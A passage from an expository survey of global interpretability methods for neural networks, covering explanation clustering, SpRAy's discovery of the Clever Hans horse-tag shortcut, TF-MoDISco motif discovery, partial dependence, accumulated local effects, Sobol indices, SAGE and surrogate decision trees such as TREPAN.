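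The K-medoids clustering algorithm then picks K of the explanations as centres and assigns every other explanation to the nearest one. It replaces each centre with the member of its group that has the smallest total distance to the rest, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The user gets K typical explanations, the number of inputs each one represents, and a list of those inputs. SP-LIME, an earlier extension of LIME, also selects a small set of varied explanations, but doesn't report how many inputs each one represents.

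With Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) and K = 2, GAM would divide the running example into its two triangles. This would clearly improve on averaging, because the user would learn that x1 matters more for half of the inputs and x2 for the other half. But GAM would give the same result for x1 + x2, because it also discards the signs. Clustering the signed gradients would work better here, since they take only two values, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), one for each linear region. The user would still have to work out which inputs belong to which group.

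Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. In one group of cases only A predicted the class, and in the other only B did. They trained a small network to 99% accuracy and explained 2,000 test cases, half from each group:

| Explanations from | Cases where A dominates | Cases where B dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LIME | 953 | 1,047 |
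| Integrated Gradients | 610 | 1,390 |

LIME came close to the correct split, and also when A was the useful feature in 75% of cases, where it estimated 72%. Integrated Gradients was far off, even though the researchers had searched for a baseline that gave a neutral prediction. They report that the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline, and that with DeepLIFT feature importance did too. Clustering can't correct this because the scores are its only input.

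The evidence from real data is weaker. On a dataset of poisonous and edible mushrooms, GAM found three groups with each of three attribution methods, and on average 7 of its top 10 features matched those of a separate model made of decision trees. As Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, equally accurate models can rely on different features, so this match doesn't show that GAM described the network correctly. The groups also overlapped a good deal. With DeepLIFT, all three shared an average of 8 of their top 10 features, so three groups may not have been needed.

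In a user study, 55 people saw a bar chart of GAM's scores for ten unnamed features in a credit model, and had to remove the three least important. In 94% of cases they chose the three features that the researchers had filled with random noise. This result confirms that GAM gave the noise low scores, but the task otherwise mostly tests whether people can read a bar chart. Another 55 people, all working in credit modelling, compared GAM with SP-LIME and split almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

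### Spectral relevance analysis and the horse tag

Grouping explanations can also reveal a strategy that nobody expected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.) About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag from the same online picture library, and one classifier had learned to recognise horses by the tag.

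The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that passes statistics about small image patches to a linear model, though people often tell this story about deep networks. A deep network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider. The test scores did not reveal this difference, since average precision on horses was 80.5% for the older model and 81.6% for the network.

The researchers first noticed the tag while looking through heat maps by hand. They then showed that their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, could find it with much less work. SpRAy computes a heat map for every image in a class with layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks the maps to a common size such as 20 by 20, and links each map to the ones most like it. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, let W be the table of these numbers, and let D be a table with each map's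 number of links on its diagonal. The matrix L = D − W has the property that, for any list v of one number per map,

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all pairs of maps.

The sum is 0 only if linked maps have the same number. When the maps fall into three groups with no links between them, v can take a different value on each group, and L has exactly three eigenvalues equal to 0. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the first eigenvalues are small rather than 0, and the number of eigenvalues before a jump indicates how many groups there are.

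SpRAy separated four strategies that the older model used to classify horse pictures, each relying on a different feature: a horse with a rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles at show-jumping events. When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

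SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that the manual search had missed. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. This often left plain blue strips at the top and bottom of aeroplane photographs, and one cluster of heat maps was concentrated on those strips. Replacing the padding with random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score, while adding plain sky-blue padding to pictures without aeroplanes raised it. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the padding was only a partial shortcut.

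A later test was less encouraging. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to try to identify which images had a known misleading feature. They applied it to networks trained on nine versions of five image datasets, each with such a feature. In most versions, the feature matched the label so closely that each group of exceptions made up only 10 images in 1,000. SpRAy produced usable results for five of the nine versions.

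SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the feature was the brightness of a plain background. When the feature was a watermark's opacity, only 20% of the images that SpRAy put in one of the small groups belonged there. SpRAy found no usable groups for a network that used a person's gender to predict whether they were blond.

Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, an approach developed in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). They doubt that someone who didn't already know what to look for would have found the same groups. Their test was harder than the original because the exceptions were rare and every image had a watermark of some strength. But rare exceptions and gradual features are common in practice, so SpRAy seems more useful for finding possible problems than for showing that a network has none.

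In some of the apparent failures, the analysis may have found a different feature that the network was using. On microscope images of tissue, SpRAy missed the colour difference between images from two hospitals but picked out images partly covered by a black bar. The bar appeared in only one class, so the network may well have been using it.

### From scores on DNA to motifs

SpRAy compares heat maps position by position, which works for padding at the edge of an image or a tag near the corner. It is less suitable for DNA, where the same motif can appear anywhere in a sequence. TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe in detail, cuts out the important segments before comparing them. It takes a score for every letter of every sequence, usually from DeepLIFT, and proceeds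 as follows:

1. It adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps the windows whose totals stand out from noise, which it can estimate from shuffled sequences. Each of these windows, with a few letters on either side, is a "seqlet".
2. If the network predicts several things at once, it sorts the seqlets by which predictions they raise or lower.
3. It measures how similar the seqlets are, allowing for shifts in position and for the fact that a motif can lie on either strand of the DNA.
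4. It clusters similar seqlets, lines them up and combines each cluster into a motif.

The older approach looked at individual filters, the units in a network's first layer that respond to short patterns. But a network often spreads one motif over several filters, so the same motif shows up in pieces or more than once. A DeepLIFT score accounts for every unit between the input and the output, so it already combines the pieces.

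TF-MoDISco also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate how much each letter would have contributed if it had been present. Suppose a position contains an A, the baseline is 0, and the DeepLIFT multipliers are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for G. The actual score is 0.1, but the hypothetical score for G is 0.9, which suggests that the network responds to a motif with a G there. Hypothetical scores make it easier to match two imperfect copies of the same motif. They assume that the multipliers would stay the same if the letter changed, which isn't guaranteed in a network with many linear regions.

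The choice of similarity measure also matters. Correlation multiplies scores together, so the largest one can dominate. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). The list (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) matches them at only one position but has a correlation of 0.98 with them, while (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) matches at six positions and has a correlation of 0.87. For this reason, TF-MoDISco's final comparison uses a version of Jaccard similarity, which divides the overlap between two lists of scores by their combined extent.

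The best evidence that this works on a large scale comes from *ChromBPNet*, a network that predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. TF-MoDISco reduced the network's scores across the accessible regions of five human cell lines to between 41 and 60 distinct motifs per cell line, after duplicates were merged. Many belong to proteins already known to be active in those cells. In one cell line, they included a combined motif for GATA1 and TAL1, the two proteins from the DeepLIFT experiment on artificial DNA. The researchers also checked the motifs against the network's predictions.

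A list of a few dozen motifs is a far shorter description of the network than its weights, and a biologist can use it. But the list is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how the effect of one motif depends on the others or on the distance between them.

The list also depends on what the network was trained to predict. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, a study of mouse stem cells, trained one network to predict accessibility and another to predict where five proteins bind, using the same 154,827 stretches of DNA. According to an earlier version, *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, the binding network yielded the expected motifs for all five proteins, but the accessibility network yielded no motif for one of them, Nanog. The list of motifs can't show whether Nanog has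 little effect on accessibility, the network failed to learn the effect, or the scores missed it.

### From parts of images to rules

A different approach combines sufficient reasons instead of scores. In the loan model, having a salary is a sufficient reason for some approvals, and having a guarantor is one for others. Suppose again that half of applicants have each, independently. The reason "has a salary" covers two-thirds of the approved applicants, and "has a guarantor" covers the rest. Together, the two reasons describe exactly when the model approves a loan.

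Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, do something similar for images. They divide each image into small regions and search for minimal sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's score when everything else is blurred. One image often has several such sets. People label parts, such as a bird's head, wings and beak, in a small share of the images, and the system transfers those labels to the other images by matching the network's internal features. Each set of regions then becomes a rule such as "head, wing and beak". A greedy algorithm picks the rule that covers the most images, then the rule that covers the most remaining images, and so on.

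These rules are easy to read, and Rathore and Tadepalli check how many new images the rules cover instead of counting only the images that produced them. But the labels are a weak point, since the system labels an average of 84% of regions correctly. If errors were independent, a rule based on three regions would have all its labels right only about 60% of the time.

The rules also show which parts of the bird the network relies on, but not what it detects in them. In the loan model's rules, "has a salary" means the same thing for every applicant, whereas "head" covers heads of every shape and colour. A rule saying that the head and wing are enough to identify a bee-eater is therefore incomplete, since other birds have heads and wings too. Rathore and Tadepalli also caution that one explanation may hold for several classes, so the rules can't replace the classifier.

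### What a collection of explanations can miss

Averaging or grouping many explanations reduces errors that vary randomly from one input to the next, but not systematic errors, such as those from a poor baseline. Such errors are probably why Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT missed most of the dominant variants in the height study by Reynolds and Pan, even after averaging over thousands of people.

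A collection of explanations also can't include behaviour that never occurs in the sample, such as the response to a backdoor's trigger. Rare behaviour can be missed too, because one or two unusual heat maps are unlikely to form a cluster, and SpRAy had trouble even with groups of ten.

The best reply is that people can treat a repeated pattern as a hypothesis and test it without relying on the attributions. Pasting the horse tag onto a picture of a car would have shown that the tag mattered even if every heat map had been wrong. On this view, attributions only need to suggest good experiments, and the horse tag and the blue padding suggest that they can.

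This reply seems right about the patterns a method finds, since an experiment will show which are false alarms. It doesn't help with the patterns the method misses, because nobody will think to test them. Finding those requires changing the inputs systematically, without relying on explanations to choose which ones to change.

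## Can a network's dependence on its inputs be measured directly over a dataset?

Researchers can also change the inputs systematically across a whole dataset and record how the outputs change. The results still depend on the choice of inputs, but errors in attribution scores can't affect them because this method doesn't use explanations of single predictions.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, sets one feature to the same value v in every example, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs. For the first feature and n examples, the formula is

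PD₁(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ₂, …, xᵢd),

where xᵢ₂ to xᵢd are the other features of example i. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. In the running example, |x1 − x2|, the curve for x1 is its average distance from a random number between 0 and 1, which is (x1 − 1/2)² + 1/4, as in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's scores.

This is a shallow U that falls from 1/2 to 1/4 in the middle and returns to 1/2. It is the correct average, but the output doesn't follow it for any particular x2. For each fixed x2, the curve is a V with its point at x2, and averaging these V's produces the U. If x2 is 0.9, for example, the output falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 as x1 rises from 0 to 0.9, and then rises again. Statisticians sometimes draw the separate curves for a few dozen examples in an individual conditional expectation plot. Anyone who coloured those curves by x2 could work out the rule.

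### What if the features are correlated?

Setting a feature to the same value in every example can create inputs that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

Suppose x1 is always larger than x2 in the running example, with inputs spread evenly over that half of the square. On these inputs the network computes x1 − x2, so raising x1 always raises the output. But partial dependence pairs each value of x1 with every value of x2, including values larger than x1. As a result, the partial dependence curve falls until x1 reaches about 0.29 and then rises.

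One alternative is to average only over real examples in which x1 is close to the chosen value. This gives a line with a slope of 1/2, although the network's slope in x1 is 1. Inputs with a larger x1 also tend to have a larger x2, which lowers the output, so the line mixes the effects of the two features.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid both problems. The method works as follows:

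1. It divides the feature's range into K intervals with about the same number of examples in each.
2. For every example in an interval, it moves the feature to the interval's upper end and then to its lower end, keeps the other features fixed, and records the difference in output.
3. It averages these differences within each interval.
4. It adds up the averages from left to right, which gives a curve.

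As the intervals shrink, the curve becomes

ALE₁(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz,

where z runs from the feature's lowest value to v, and E[…] is the average slope among examples with x1 = z. (A constant then shifts the curve so that its mean is 0.) On the half-square, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the curve is a line with the correct slope. On the full square, where the features are independent, the average slope at z is 2z − 1, which accumulates to the same U as partial dependence.

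The method also takes less computation than partial dependence, because it runs the network twice per example instead of once for each point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence takes 25 times as many evaluations for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

Apley compared accumulated local effects with partial dependence on small neural networks. The two features were nearly equal in all 200 training examples, and the target was x1 + x2² plus noise. Over 50 repetitions with new data, the networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. The accumulated local effects were close to the true line and parabola every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

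But this experiment compares the curves with the function that generated the data, not with what each network computes. The networks' outputs far from the training data were arbitrary, and partial dependence included them in its averages, which makes it a poor guide to the data. An auditor may still want to know about these outputs if the network could receive such inputs in use.

Neither curve is enough when features interact strongly. If a model multiplies two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat, while the accumulated local effect is ρ(x1² − 1). Apley thinks it matters little in practice which curve is better, because neither should be interpreted without the interaction.

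### Shares of the variance

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures how strong the interactions are. It writes the network as a sum,

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …,

where f₀ is the mean output, the fᵢ are the separate effects of single features, the fᵢⱼ are interactions between pairs, and later terms involve larger groups. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) traces the idea to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. If the features are independent, each fᵢ is the partial dependence curve minus the mean output. The terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. A Sobol index is one term's share of that total.

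In the running example, the mean output is 1/3. The mean squared output is the mean squared difference between two independent uniform numbers, which is 1/6. The total variance is therefore

1/6 − (1/3)² = 1/18.

The separate effect of x1 is (x1 − 1/2)² − 1/12. Its variance is the mean of (x1 − 1/2)⁴ minus the square of the mean of (x1 − 1/2)², or

1/80 − 1/144 = 1/180.

By symmetry, x2 has the same variance, and the interaction accounts for the rest.

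| Term | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 1/180 | 10% |
| x2 alone | 1/180 | 10% |
| Interaction | 8/180 | 80% |

Adding the two separate effects to the mean output gives

(x1 − 1/2)² + (x2 − 1/2)² + 1/6.

This function has the smallest mean squared error of any function that adds a term depending only on x1 to a term depending only on x2. It still leaves 80% of the variance unexplained, and at (1, 1) it gives 2/3 where the network gives 0. Therefore, no list of separate feature effects can describe this network.

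The decomposition at least measures how much such a list would leave out, which a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values doesn't. A quick check is a feature's total index, which counts every term that includes the feature. Here it is 90% for both features, and the gap between that and 10% shows that interactions dominate.

The standard pick-freeze method estimates these indices by combining random inputs. For example, it can combine (0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6) into (0.8, 0.6), which shares only x1 with the first input. Over many such pairs, the covariance between the outputs at the first and mixed inputs equals the variance due to x1 alone. Estimating all the single-feature and total indices takes N(d + 2) evaluations for N samples and d features. For 784 pixels and 10,000 samples, that is about 7.9 million, which is manageable for a small network. But *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm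 for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) reports that estimating all the indices, including every interaction, requires a number of evaluations equal to 2^d times the sample size. With many features, researchers can therefore learn how much of the variance comes from interactions, but not which interactions matter.

In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) extended the calculation to much larger problems, but with a network's weights as the inputs instead of its features. They simulated analog chips, which store weights imprecisely, to find which weights' errors affect the output most. They ran each network many times with random errors in all the weights at once. For each weight, they sorted the runs into 50 bins by that weight's value and compared the variance of the output within bins with its overall variance. They used the same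 runs for every weight, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of weights.

An analysis of an image classifier with 174,128 weights used 750,000 runs. Only 1,205 weights had indices that stood out from the noise, and together they accounted for about 28% of the variance in accuracy. The rest could come from interactions or from many effects too small to detect, and this method can't separate the two. Noise is a serious problem at this scale. In a test function with 1,000 inputs, the separate effects explained 35% of the variance, but the positive estimates from 1,000 runs added up to 437%. It took 100,000 runs to bring the total down to 36%.

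### What changes the output and what improves accuracy

Sobol indices measure how much each feature changes the output, whether or not the output is right. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, measure how much each feature improves accuracy. Their method is called SAGE, for Shapley additive global importance. It uses a loss, which is a number for how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error. Let f_S be the network's average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The predictive power of S is

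v(S) = average loss of the mean prediction − average loss of f_S.

SAGE divides the features' combined predictive power among them with the same Shapley formula that SHAP uses for a single output. A feature's score is the average gain in predictive power from adding it, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Suppose the correct answer in the running example is always |x1 − x2| and the loss is the squared error. Then x1 alone has a predictive power of 1/180, and both features together have 10/180. Adding x1 first gains 1/180 and adding it second gains 9/180, so its score is the average, 5/180, and x2 gets the same score. Each score includes the feature's own 10% of the variance and half of the 80% that comes from the interaction. A network that computed x1 + x2 perfectly would also give a 50–50 split, even though that sum has no interaction, so the split doesn't show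 whether the features interact.

Measuring accuracy and measuring sensitivity can give very different results when the network makes mistakes. Suppose the network computes x1 + x2 but the correct answer is x1 + x2/2. Each feature accounts for half of the output's variance, but the SAGE score for x2 is exactly 0, because responding to x2 twice as strongly as it should reduces the network's accuracy as much as ignoring x2 would. An auditor who wants to know whether a credit model uses age should therefore measure changes in the output.

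Measuring an input's effect on accuracy is more useful for monitoring a model in service. Using bank marketing data and a model built from decision trees, Covert and colleagues added 1 to the month code in every test case. The SAGE score for the month fell sharply, which pointed to the corrupted feature.

SAGE estimates its scores by sampling, because there are too many sets of features to try. It draws an example, puts the features in a random order and reveals them one at a time. At each step, it fills in the hidden features with values from other examples, averages the predictions, and credits the fall in loss to the feature just revealed. It repeats this for many examples and orders, and stops when the largest standard error is small compared with the range of the scores. In tests by Covert and colleagues, this took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer evaluations than averaging SHAP explanations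 of the loss.

Their main experiment tested whether the scores predict how useful a set of features is. They drew thousands of random sets of features, trained a new model on each set, and correlated the model's performance with the total score of its features. The results for four of their five datasets were:

| Method | Bank marketing | Credit | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
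| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation importance | 0.9918 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| A separate model for each feature | 0.9666 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Leaving out one feature and retraining | 0.9779 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

Leaving out one feature fails on the digits because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so a retrained network does almost as well without any one of them. SAGE never leads permutation importance, a much simpler method, by more than 0.003, and is slightly behind it on the credit data. Only the digits model was a neural network with hidden layers. Because each set of features had its own newly trained model, the experiment reflects the information in the features more than how any one network uses them. SAGE did better in a second test on the digits, where networks trained on its top-ranked pixels were more accurate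 than those trained on pixels chosen by other methods.

In *XAI2CSI*, Guarino, Nascita and colleagues (2026) used SAGE on a network with far more inputs. They trained it to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from the way people's bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. In one version, the input was the signal's strength at four antennas, 994 frequencies and 50 moments, or 198,800 numbers. Networks trained on data from every setting were right 88% to 98% of the time, but accuracy was no higher than 28% in an office missing from the training data. After grouping the SAGE scores by antenna, frequency and time, the researchers concluded that the network relied too much on signal patterns specific to particular settings.

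The scores for individual inputs are probably rough. Guarino and colleagues filled in missing values from 200 training examples. If SAGE revealed the inputs one at a time, a single random order would take about 40 million evaluations. According to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package that includes SAGE, filling in from more examples makes the scores more stable but takes more time and memory. At this scale, the totals for whole antennas or frequency bands seem more trustworthy than the score for any single input.

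### The disagreement over correlated features

SAGE also needs a rule for replacing the values of missing features. Marginal sampling takes replacement values from random examples, which can create impossible combinations, as partial dependence does. Conditional sampling uses only values that are plausible given the known features.

The two can disagree about a feature that the network ignores. Suppose that a network simply outputs x1, and that x2 is closely correlated with x1 in the data. With marginal sampling, x2 scores 0. With conditional sampling it gets some of the credit, because knowing x2 helps to predict x1 and therefore the output. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, worked this out for averages of squared Shapley values. If both features follow a standard bell curve with correlation ρ, the scores are

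1 − 3ρ²/4 for x1 and ρ²/4 for x2.

At a correlation of 0.9, these are 0.39 and 0.20, although changing x2 would never change the output.

Conditional sampling can also hide features that the network uses. If the output is x1 + x2 and the two features have correlation ρ, the output variance that remains once x2 is known is 1 − ρ². This approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1, and so does the variance that remains once x1 is known. Both features can therefore seem less important than a third feature with a tiny coefficient.

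*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) calls marginal methods "true to the model" and conditional methods "true to the data". Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling. Their software uses marginal sampling, which they treat as an approximation they would like to replace. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues against the conditional version because it can credit features that the model doesn't use.

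This objection seems decisive when the aim is to describe a network, since a description shouldn't list inputs that have no effect. The conditional version measures something different, which can matter just as much. For example, a credit model may ignore race but use postcodes, which are correlated with race. Marginal sampling gives race a score of 0, but an investigator looking for discrimination would still want to know that the model's decisions correlate with race.

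Zhu and Apley propose a third option based on accumulated local effects. Their method adds up small changes in output along paths that stay close to the data, so the network never has to run on inputs far from it. The variance of the results is the feature's importance, and features the network doesn't use get an importance of 0. In their tests, the rankings matched those of marginal methods when features were mildly correlated, and were more reliable when features were strongly correlated.

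### Inserting motifs into random sequences

In genomics, researchers can write their own input sequences, so they can vary one pattern while randomising everything around it. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, insert a chosen motif at a fixed position in N random sequences and calculate the mean change in output:

I = (1/N) Σₙ [f(xₙ with the motif) − f(xₙ)].

This is the partial dependence on a whole pattern, minus the average output without that pattern. Researchers can also insert two motifs and vary the distance between them to measure how spacing affects the output, which TF-MoDISco's lists of motifs don't include.

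Koo and colleagues applied the method to ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds to a short piece of RNA. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA, written with the letters A, C, G and U. They trained a separate copy of the network for each of 244 experiments and usually inserted motifs into 1,000 random RNA sequences, each 41 letters long.

For the protein RBFOX1, they tried every possible six-letter motif. The largest effect came from UGCAUG, which laboratory work had already identified as the protein's binding site. When they changed one letter of it at a time, the effects on the network's output followed laboratory measurements of binding strength. A second and third copy of the motif each raised the prediction by about as much as the first, so the network mostly adds up the effects of separate binding sites. The combined effect was smaller when two copies were very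 close together, as expected if two proteins interfered with each other.

Another protein, VTS1, binds to a motif in the loop of a hairpin, a shape that RNA forms when it folds back and pairs with itself. Koo and colleagues designed sequences that would form hairpins and inserted the motif either in the loop or in the paired stem. ResidualBind's predictions were higher when the motif was in the loop, so the network had learned something about folding even though its only input was the RNA sequence.

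They also found an unintended dependence. In nearly all the experiments, adding the letters GCGCGC near the 3′ end of the RNA raised the predicted binding of a sequence that contained the protein's motif. They don't know why, but suspect a step in the laboratory procedure. This result would be useful to an auditor because it holds across many proteins and the size of the effect was measured.

The method depends on the random sequences being realistic, for the same reason that partial dependence has trouble with correlated features. This was a minor problem here because the RNA sequences in the original experiments were designed to be highly diverse. The main results also held across seven ways of choosing the background sequences. Natural genomes have more structure, so a random background could give a network inputs unlike those it was trained on.

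*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2019) describes a similar experiment with BPNet, a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. Its predictions for the protein Nanog rose strongly when a second Nanog motif was nearby. Koo and Ploenzke stress that such results show what causes a network's predictions to change, and that claims about biology still need laboratory tests.

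Later studies used the method on a larger scale. *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation* inserted motifs into 25,000 training sequences for CANYA, a network that predicts whether protein fragments will clump together. The training sequences were random, so they made a realistic background. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* tested 138 pairs of motifs in networks for 189 cell types, using 100 background sequences per cell type.

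Researchers have to choose which patterns to insert. There are only 4,096 six-letter motifs, so Koo and colleagues could try them all, but these form more than eight million pairs, and the distance between the motifs in each pair can vary. They recommend using attribution methods to find promising patterns before testing them this way, but then the tests can also miss the patterns that attribution misses.

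## Can a network be rewritten as a formula or a tree that people can read?

Researchers can look for a readable model, such as a decision tree or a formula, that does the same job as the whole network. They then don't have to choose patterns to test. The more closely the two match, the more the model reveals about the network.

### Decision trees that imitate a network

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above €30,000. Each series of answers leads to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Researchers normally train a tree on examples labeled with the correct predictions. To build a surrogate, they replace those labels with the network's outputs, so the tree learns to imitate the network, including its mistakes.

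Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an early method of this kind, TREPAN, in 1996. An ordinary tree runs short of examples as it grows, because every question divides them further. TREPAN avoids this by running the network on new inputs:

1. It labels the training examples with the network's predictions and starts with a single leaf.
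2. It picks the leaf where the tree and the network disagree on the largest share of all inputs.
3. It generates random inputs that would reach that leaf, until it has at least 1,000 examples there, and runs the network on them.
4. It replaces the leaf with the question that best separates the network's classes, and returns to step 2.

TREPAN stops growing the tree when each leaf almost certainly covers a single class, or when the tree reaches a size limit. A question in the tree can combine several conditions, such as whether at least two of three are true. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so, like partial dependence, it can create applicants who could not exist. Parts of the tree may then describe how the network treats those applicants.

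The usual measure of a surrogate's faithfulness is its fidelity. For a classifier, this is the percentage of test examples on which the surrogate and the network agree. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 questions per tree:

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
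| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than the trees trained directly on the data. For protein-coding DNA, the directly trained tree had 155 questions.

The fidelity figures need a baseline, because any two accurate classifiers agree on most cases, whatever features they rely on. If the promoter network and its tree made their mistakes independently, they would still agree about 81% of the time, so 85.7% is weak evidence that they work the same way. For heart disease, the corresponding figure is 72%, which makes 94.1% much more convincing. *NN2Rules* (2022), which describes a method for extracting rules from a network, also measures fidelity on the cases the network gets wrong, where a surrogate can't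 score well just by being accurate.

### Fidelity and size

In the running example, |x1 − x2|, suppose that a tree divides the square into equal cells and predicts the mean output in each:

| Cells | Share of the output's variance explained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 84% |
| 64 | 96% |
| 256 | 99% |

The tree never becomes exact, because each split tests only one feature and the tree has to approximate the diagonal with small steps. A person reading the 64-cell version would probably not recognise it as a distance. Programs that choose one split at a time also have trouble finding a good first split. Splitting on x1 at 1/2 explains none of the variance until the tree also splits on x2 at 1/2, and the best single split explains only 3%.

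*ReasonX* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its experiments. As surrogate trees for whole models grew deeper, their fidelity rose and then levelled off, while the number of leaves grew exponentially. Trees that imitated a model only near one input reached high fidelity while still small.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the trade-off as choosing the surrogate that minimises

imitation error + λ × size.

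The number λ sets how much fidelity the user will give up for a shorter description. The network does not determine λ, so one network can have many equally legitimate surrogates.

Even with a fixed size, the tree may not be stable. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data and draw new inputs from it. They prove that the tree settles down as the number of samples grows. In practice, they extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk, and on average only 52% of the corresponding questions matched between two trees with 2,000 samples per question. With 20,000 samples, the figure was 67%. (That model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but the same uncertainty applies to networks.)

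Networks can also be harder for a tree to imitate than other models. On a dataset of student grades, the mean squared difference between the tree's predictions and the original model's was 0.40 for a random forest and 4.27 for a neural network. On a dataset about cars' fuel use, the forest and the network were about equally easy to imitate.

### Rules instead of trees

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, fitted if-then rules to a network that sorted online posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The network's input had 30,346 features, one for each word. For each post, they multiplied every word's value by its gradient and kept only the sign. They then gave the signs for the 1,000 most informative words to a standard rule-learning program.

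When the rules assigned a post to a class, the network agreed 95% of the time, but the rules found only 69% of the posts that the network put in each class. These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the best of many runs whose scores varied widely. The rules could also be hard to read. One rule for electronics has nine conditions, including the absence of "medication" and "key", which helps to exclude the other classes. The rules use gradients, so nobody can apply them to a new post without running the network.

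### Can a surrogate match the network exactly?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that approximate a model from those that must match it on every input. It reports that Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to turn any random forest into a single equivalent tree of minimal size. A ReLU network generally has no equivalent tree that tests one feature at a time, as the diagonal in the running example shows. A tree that tested weighted sums of features and had a formula at each leaf could match the network, but it would amount to a list of linear regions.

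Another option is to train the network so that a small tree can imitate it. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) adds a training penalty that leads to shorter trees, with fidelity of at least 90% in all but one case. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports an average fidelity of 89% and argues that 100% would be undesirable because a network that always agreed with a small tree would have no advantage over it. Pushing fidelity towards 100% also reduced accuracy.

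A tree or rule set is a surrogate for the network, and its fidelity is how often the two agree on a particular set of inputs. Building and scoring the surrogate both require data, or at least a rule for generating inputs. A tree can have 99% fidelity and still omit a backdoor if the trigger doesn't appear in the test examples.

### Polynomials from Taylor expansions

A polynomial is a weighted sum of features, their powers and their products, such as 4x1 − 3x2x3. People can read its coefficients much as they read those of a linear model, and the products show which features interact.

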